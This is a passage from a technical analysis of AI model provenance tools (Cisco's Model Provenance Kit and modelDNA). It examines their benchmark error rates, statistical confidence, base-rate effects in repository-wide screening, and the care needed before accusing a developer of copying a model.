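The program can calculate the identity score for any pair, so the fix is simple. Chang and colleagues used only this score when they compared Nemotron and Qwen models with version 1.1.0 of the kit, because it ranks all the models in the catalogue on one scale. A user who wants to know about ancestry should also use only this score, and treat matching settings as a reason to compare the weights.

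### Cisco's 111 pairs

Cisco tested the program on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs with a threshold of 0.70 and found four errors. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives the precision as 98.1% and the recall as 94.6%. Only one combination of four errors produces these figures:

| | Program reports a match | Program reports no match |
|---|---|---|
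| 55 related pairs | 52 | 3 |
| 56 unrelated pairs | 1 | 55 |

Cisco says that all four errors involved extreme changes to the architecture, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a 4-layer one half as wide, or rebuilding a vocabulary before further training. These changes could explain the three missed pairs, but not the false match, because neither model in an unrelated pair was made by changing the other. Cisco does not identify the falsely matched pair, although a false match is the error that matters most to someone facing an accusation. One false match in 56 unrelated pairs is a false positive rate of 1.8%, and the true rate could be as high as 8%.

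The result is probably also somewhat optimistic. According to Cisco's documentation, the developers weighted the signals using a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one. They gave more weight to signals with a high Cohen's d (the difference between the average scores of related and unrelated pairs, divided by the spread within each group), so a signal that happened to separate these particular pairs well would have received too much weight.

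The benchmark threshold also differs from the ones users see. A pair with a score of 0.68 counts as unrelated in the benchmark, but the program labels it a "Weak Match". By default, a scan lists up to three candidates that score at least 0.50. Some of them may have the verdict "Not Matched", so being listed is weak evidence of a match.

Users also have to download the weight fingerprints separately. In version 1.0.0 of the kit, dated 4 May 2026 on the Python package site PyPI (2026), a scan without this download relies only on metadata and tokenizers.

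### How modelDNA reads 2% of a model

The modelDNA tool always reads a model's weights, but only a small part of them. Bin Adil and Aamir report that it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of the roughly 15 gigabytes in a 7-billion-weight model. A scan takes about two minutes on a computer without a graphics card.

Two samples are comparable only if they come from the same positions. The tool therefore calculates the positions from a fixed seed, the tensor's role (such as "attention query"), the layer number and the tensor's size. It ignores the tensor's name, which an uploader may have changed. For each large tensor, this gives 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive numbers. A Llama-type model with 32 layers has seven large matrices in each, so at two bytes per number the sample comes to

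$$32 \times 7 \times 32 \times 16{,}384 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 235 \text{ MB}$$

The tool stores the result as a fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes. The fingerprints of all 37 reference models fit in a 57-megabyte download, so a scan has to fetch data only for the unknown model.

The tool calculates four measures of similarity: the correlation between the layers' standard deviations, the cosine between normalization layers and biases, the cosine between the sampled weights, and the correlation between the largest singular values. A logistic model combines them into a probability by converting their weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1. Bin Adil and Aamir don't allow negative weights in the sum, so greater similarity on one measure can never lower the probability.

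The two programs handle missing measurements in opposite ways. When Cisco's program cannot calculate a signal, it drops it and gives the others more weight. modelDNA fills the gap with the average for unrelated models. Suppose five signals count equally, two of them give 0.9 and 0.8, and the other three are missing. Dropping the missing ones gives an average of 0.85. If unrelated models average 0.4 on each missing signal, filling the gaps gives

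$$\frac{0.9 + 0.8 + 3 \times 0.4}{5} = 0.58$$

The first approach can produce a confident match from two measurements that agree by chance. The second will miss more altered derivatives, but a lack of evidence should not make an accusation stronger.

| | Model Provenance Kit | modelDNA |
|---|---|---|
| Data read for a 7-billion-weight model | Settings first, then the full weights if needed | 100 to 300 MB |
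| Reference models | About 150 | 37 |
| Missing measurements | Dropped | Replaced by the average for unrelated models |
| Score for a match | Above 0.75, or matching settings | 0.90 or higher |
| Undecided | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| Benchmark | 4 errors in 111 pairs | No errors in 120 pairs |

### When the tool abstains

modelDNA gives one of eight verdicts: exact copy, quantized copy, fine-tune, heavier descendant, likely merge, same family but unresolved, no match, or not enough data. A probability between 0.50 and 0.90 leads to the unresolved verdict.

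The tool also abstains when two versions of a model are too similar to tell apart. For example, a fine-tune of Mistral-7B v0.1 may match v0.3 almost as well as it matches v0.1. If two candidates from one family pass the threshold and their probabilities are within 0.03 of each other, the tool reports a tie. The investigator then knows the family and can look for the version in the documents or compare the full weights.

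A tool can lower its false positive rate by abstaining, so readers also need to know how often it abstains. Bin Adil and Aamir chose 15 models with documented parents and compared them with eight candidate base models. They excluded SOLAR-10.7B and a copy quantized with GPTQ from the main score because they expected the tool to abstain on both. The true parent ranked first for each of the other 13, but one of these, AlphaMonarch-7B, received the unresolved verdict although its probability was over 0.99. The tool therefore gave a definite verdict for at most 12 of the 15.

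The report on modelDNA also claims that no pair had a probability between 0.50 and 0.90, but its own table gives 0.66 for the highest-scoring unrelated pair. The tool would have labeled that pair "suggestive, not conclusive". Under the benchmark's rules this isn't a false positive, but a reader could easily take it as a hint of copying.

One of the definite verdicts was also partly wrong. The tool correctly identified Llama-2-7B as the parent of Nous-Hermes-Llama-2-7B, but it labeled the model a quantized copy when it is a light fine-tune. The tool classifies one model as a format conversion of the other if their number formats differ and their cosine is above 0.999. These two models were in BF16 and FP16, and their cosine was 0.9998.

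A cosine threshold of 0.9998 is too loose to distinguish a format conversion from a fine-tune. It allows the weights to change by about 2%, whereas rounding typical FP16 weights to BF16 changes them by only about 0.15%, which gives a cosine of about 0.999999. An investigator can tell the two apart by rounding the parent's weights to BF16 and comparing tensor hashes. A plain conversion should match exactly, while a fine-tune will not. Mistaking a fine-tune for a conversion matters to a licensor who treats a converted copy differently from a new model, but it does not affect the identification of the parent.

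### What no errors in 107 pairs can show

The benchmark also included 107 unrelated pairs, and none reached the 0.90 threshold. That does not mean that the false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing no false positives is $(1-p)^{107}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/107} \approx 2.8\%$$

so the result is compatible with any rate up to about 3%. By the same reasoning, finding 13 parents out of 13 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 79%. Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 unrelated pairs without an error.

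The pairs are not independent either. They reuse the same 21 models (13 models and eight candidates), so one model with unusual weights could cause errors in several pairs. In the extreme case where the 107 pairs carry only as much information as 21 independent ones, the upper limit rises to 13%.

Some of the pairs were also easy. Models from different families often have tensors of different shapes, and the tool then fills in the missing measurements with the averages for unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir left out wrong parents from the right family, such as Mistral-7B v0.3 for a fine-tune of v0.1, because those models are related. That is reasonable when measuring false accusations, but the resulting false positive rate doesn't measure how often the tool confuses close versions.

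Bin Adil and Aamir interpret their result as no errors at this scale, and they plan to expand the benchmark to 300 pairs. Their synthetic tests, which run after every code change, also produced no false positives. These tests help catch bugs but can't measure how often real models from different developers happen to look alike.

### When true matches are rare

Even an accurate screen produces many false matches when it checks a whole repository for derivatives of one model. If $\pi$ is the share of models that really are derivatives, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then the precision is

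$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

If a repository holds a million models and 10,000 are derivatives of the model in question, a screen with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate finds 9,500 of the derivatives. It also flags 9,900 of the other 990,000 models. Slightly more than half of the 19,400 flagged models are therefore unrelated, which is a precision of 49%.

The investigator then runs a confirmation with 98% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate on the 19,400 flagged models. If its errors are independent of the screen's, the numbers become:

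| | Derivatives reported | Unrelated models reported | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the screen | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% | 95% |
| After the confirmation | 9,310 | about 10 | 99.9% | 93% |

The screen reads 200 terabytes, at 0.2 gigabytes per model, and the confirmations read another 291, at 15 gigabytes each, for a total of about 490 terabytes. Running the confirmation on every model would read 15,000 terabytes, about 30 times as much. It would find 490 more derivatives but also report 990 unrelated models as derivatives, for a precision of 91%.

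Computing time is manageable too. A million scans of two minutes each would take one computer almost four years, but a hundred computers could finish in two weeks.

Because the confirmation removes most false matches, the screen can be less strict. Suppose a lower threshold raises the screen's recall to 99% but triples its false positive rate to 3%. Then 39,600 models need confirmation, and the total rises to about 790 terabytes. Recall after both tests rises from 93% to 97%, and precision falls only to 99.7%. For someone tracing a dangerous model, finding 390 more derivatives is probably worth the extra 300 terabytes.

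These results depend heavily on how common true matches are. If the question is whether a model derives from *any* known model, 30% of cases might be true matches, and the same screen would have a precision of 98%. Every method will have higher precision on a benchmark like Cisco's, where half the pairs are related, than in a search for one model's derivatives.

The chance of a false match also depends on how many references each model is compared with. The calculation above assumes a 1% chance that an unrelated model is flagged at all. If the 1% applied to each pair instead, and every model were compared with 37 references with independent errors, the chance of at least one false match would be $1 - 0.99^{37}$, or 31%. If one in a hundred models were a derivative of anything in the database, about 97% of the flagged models would then be false matches. Checking shapes first reduces the number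 of comparisons, because most models have shapes similar to only a few of the references. Benchmarks such as modelDNA's measure errors per pair, so their rates need this correction before anyone applies them to a scan.

A tool's reported probability can mislead in the same way. The lowest probability for a related pair in modelDNA's benchmark was 0.94, for the chat version of Gemma 2B. If that figure were accurate for a collection in which half the pairs are related, the odds would be about 16 to 1. In a collection where only one pair in a hundred is related, the same evidence would give odds of 16 to 99, or a probability of 14%. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted their probabilities to synthetic models and advise users to trust the ranking and the verdict more than the exact number.

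### When both tests make the same mistake

The 99.9% figure assumes that the confirmation test is as likely to reject the screen's false matches as any other unrelated models. This is optimistic, because the screen selects the models that look most like derivatives. If the confirmation test also uses the weights, the same similarities may cause errors in both tests. For example, two developers might use the same training code and settings, which could give their models similar curves of standard deviations and similar singular values.

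The next table shows what happens to the 9,900 false matches if more of them pass the confirmation.

| Share of the screen's false matches that pass | Unrelated models reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | about 10 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 99 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 990 | 90% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 65% |

The third row is the worst case if the confirmation's false positive rate is 0.1% across all 990,000 unrelated models. That rate means 990 errors in total, and all of them could be among the models that the screen flagged. The screen would then save money but not improve precision. The last row is possible only if the 0.1% figure is wrong for this collection, perhaps because the benchmark used to measure it contained only easy pairs.

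Overlapping errors are mainly a risk to precision rather than recall. If both tests miss the same derivatives, the confirmation test rejects fewer of the ones the screen found. If the two tests have 95% and 98% recall, their combined recall is between 93% and 95%, however their errors overlap.

A confirmation is less likely to repeat the screen's errors if it relies on different evidence. For example, a screen based on curves or singular values can be followed by Zhu and colleagues' first test, which checks whether the hidden units of the two models are in the same order. There is no obvious way for similar training settings to produce a matching order. A second statistic computed from the same attention matrices, as in the Pangu dispute, is a weaker check. It also helps to measure the confirmation's error rate on unrelated pairs that passed the screen, since the confirmation will only be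 run on pairs that pass.

### Who decides which pairs are related

All these error rates depend on the benchmark pairs being labelled correctly. The `base_model` tag would be a poor source of labels, because these tools are meant to check it. Bin Adil and Aamir instead identified each parent from the publishing organization's technical reports, release notes or model cards. This makes the labels for related pairs reliable, but it also selects for models whose makers disclosed the models' origins. The tool's accuracy on undisclosed models is harder to measure, because nobody has correct labels for them.

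Labels for unrelated pairs are less certain because developers rarely document what they did not use. Chang and colleagues compared Nemotron with models from Google and Meta that have no documented Qwen ancestry, but they declined to call those models proven independent. If a tool reports a match for a pair that a benchmark labels unrelated on this basis, the match may reflect a link the developer never disclosed.

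Some labels depend on what counts as a relationship. Cisco's benchmark, in line with its Constitution, counts distilled models as related to their teachers. One of the errors involved a 4-layer student half as wide as its teacher. If that student started from random weights, a method that looks for copied weights was right to find none.

The Constitution also lists eight situations that do not count as provenance, including two different sizes from the same family, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and two separate training runs that used the same random seed. Zhang and Goldstein's statistical test counts models with the same starting weights as related, so its correct answer for two runs with the same seed would be an error by Cisco's definition. Error rates from benchmarks with different rules are not comparable until someone relabels the pairs under one set of rules.

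### From a match to an accusation

A developer wrongly named as a copier can lose contracts and reputation and face a licence dispute. Both toolkits' makers say they worry more about false accusations than about missed derivatives. Bin Adil and Aamir call a false accusation the worst failure of such a tool, and their program reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" another model. It flags a repository as inconsistent only when the weights contradict an explicit claim about its parent, so a blank `base_model` field never triggers the flag.

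When the evidence is ambiguous, Cisco's Constitution treats models as independent, on the grounds that a licensing audit or manual review may still catch a missed link, whereas a false match has immediate consequences. The Hugging Face card for Cisco's fingerprint dataset also warns against using a score to claim that a model is a copy without an independent check.

The Constitution says that a similar architecture is not enough to establish provenance, but the program can print "Confirmed Match" based on a configuration file alone. Someone who publishes that label would be making a claim that does not meet Cisco's own standard.

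The Constitution accepts three kinds of evidence, which vary in strength. Official documentation is the most direct. The second kind is verification of the checkpoint, which can mean matching hashes, comparing layers, or rerunning the steps that produced the model. Matching hashes and successful reruns are hard to dispute, but comparing layers may produce only another similarity score. The third kind is third-party analysis that has passed peer review or is widely cited. Wide citation is a weak test. For example, several later papers cite the Pangu analysis, but Pangu's origin is still unresolved.

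Chang and colleagues suggest that similarity should prompt further inquiry. The reviewer would first repeat the comparison with freshly downloaded files, because loading the same model twice by mistake produces a perfect match. The reviewer would then check for a common ancestor, since two fine-tunes of Mistral-7B will resemble each other even if neither developer has seen the other's model. Next, the reviewer can use release dates to determine which model could have been the parent. The developer should have a chance to produce early checkpoints or training logs before anyone publishes an allegation.

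Screening and confirming first also saves time on careful review. At half an hour per model, reviewing the 9,320 models left after both tests in the earlier example would take about 4,700 hours. Reviewing every model the screen flagged would take more than twice as long, and half of that time would be spent on unrelated models. About ten of the 9,320 would still be unrelated, and the reviewer could not know in advance which ones.

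The amount of evidence needed also depends on how someone plans to use it. An incident responder who suspects that a model inherited a backdoor can test for it after the screen alone, since an unnecessary test harms nobody. A licensor who wants to send a legal demand should wait for the confirmation and the documents. Determined evasion has defeated published fingerprints, so the absence of a match does not prove that a model is independent.
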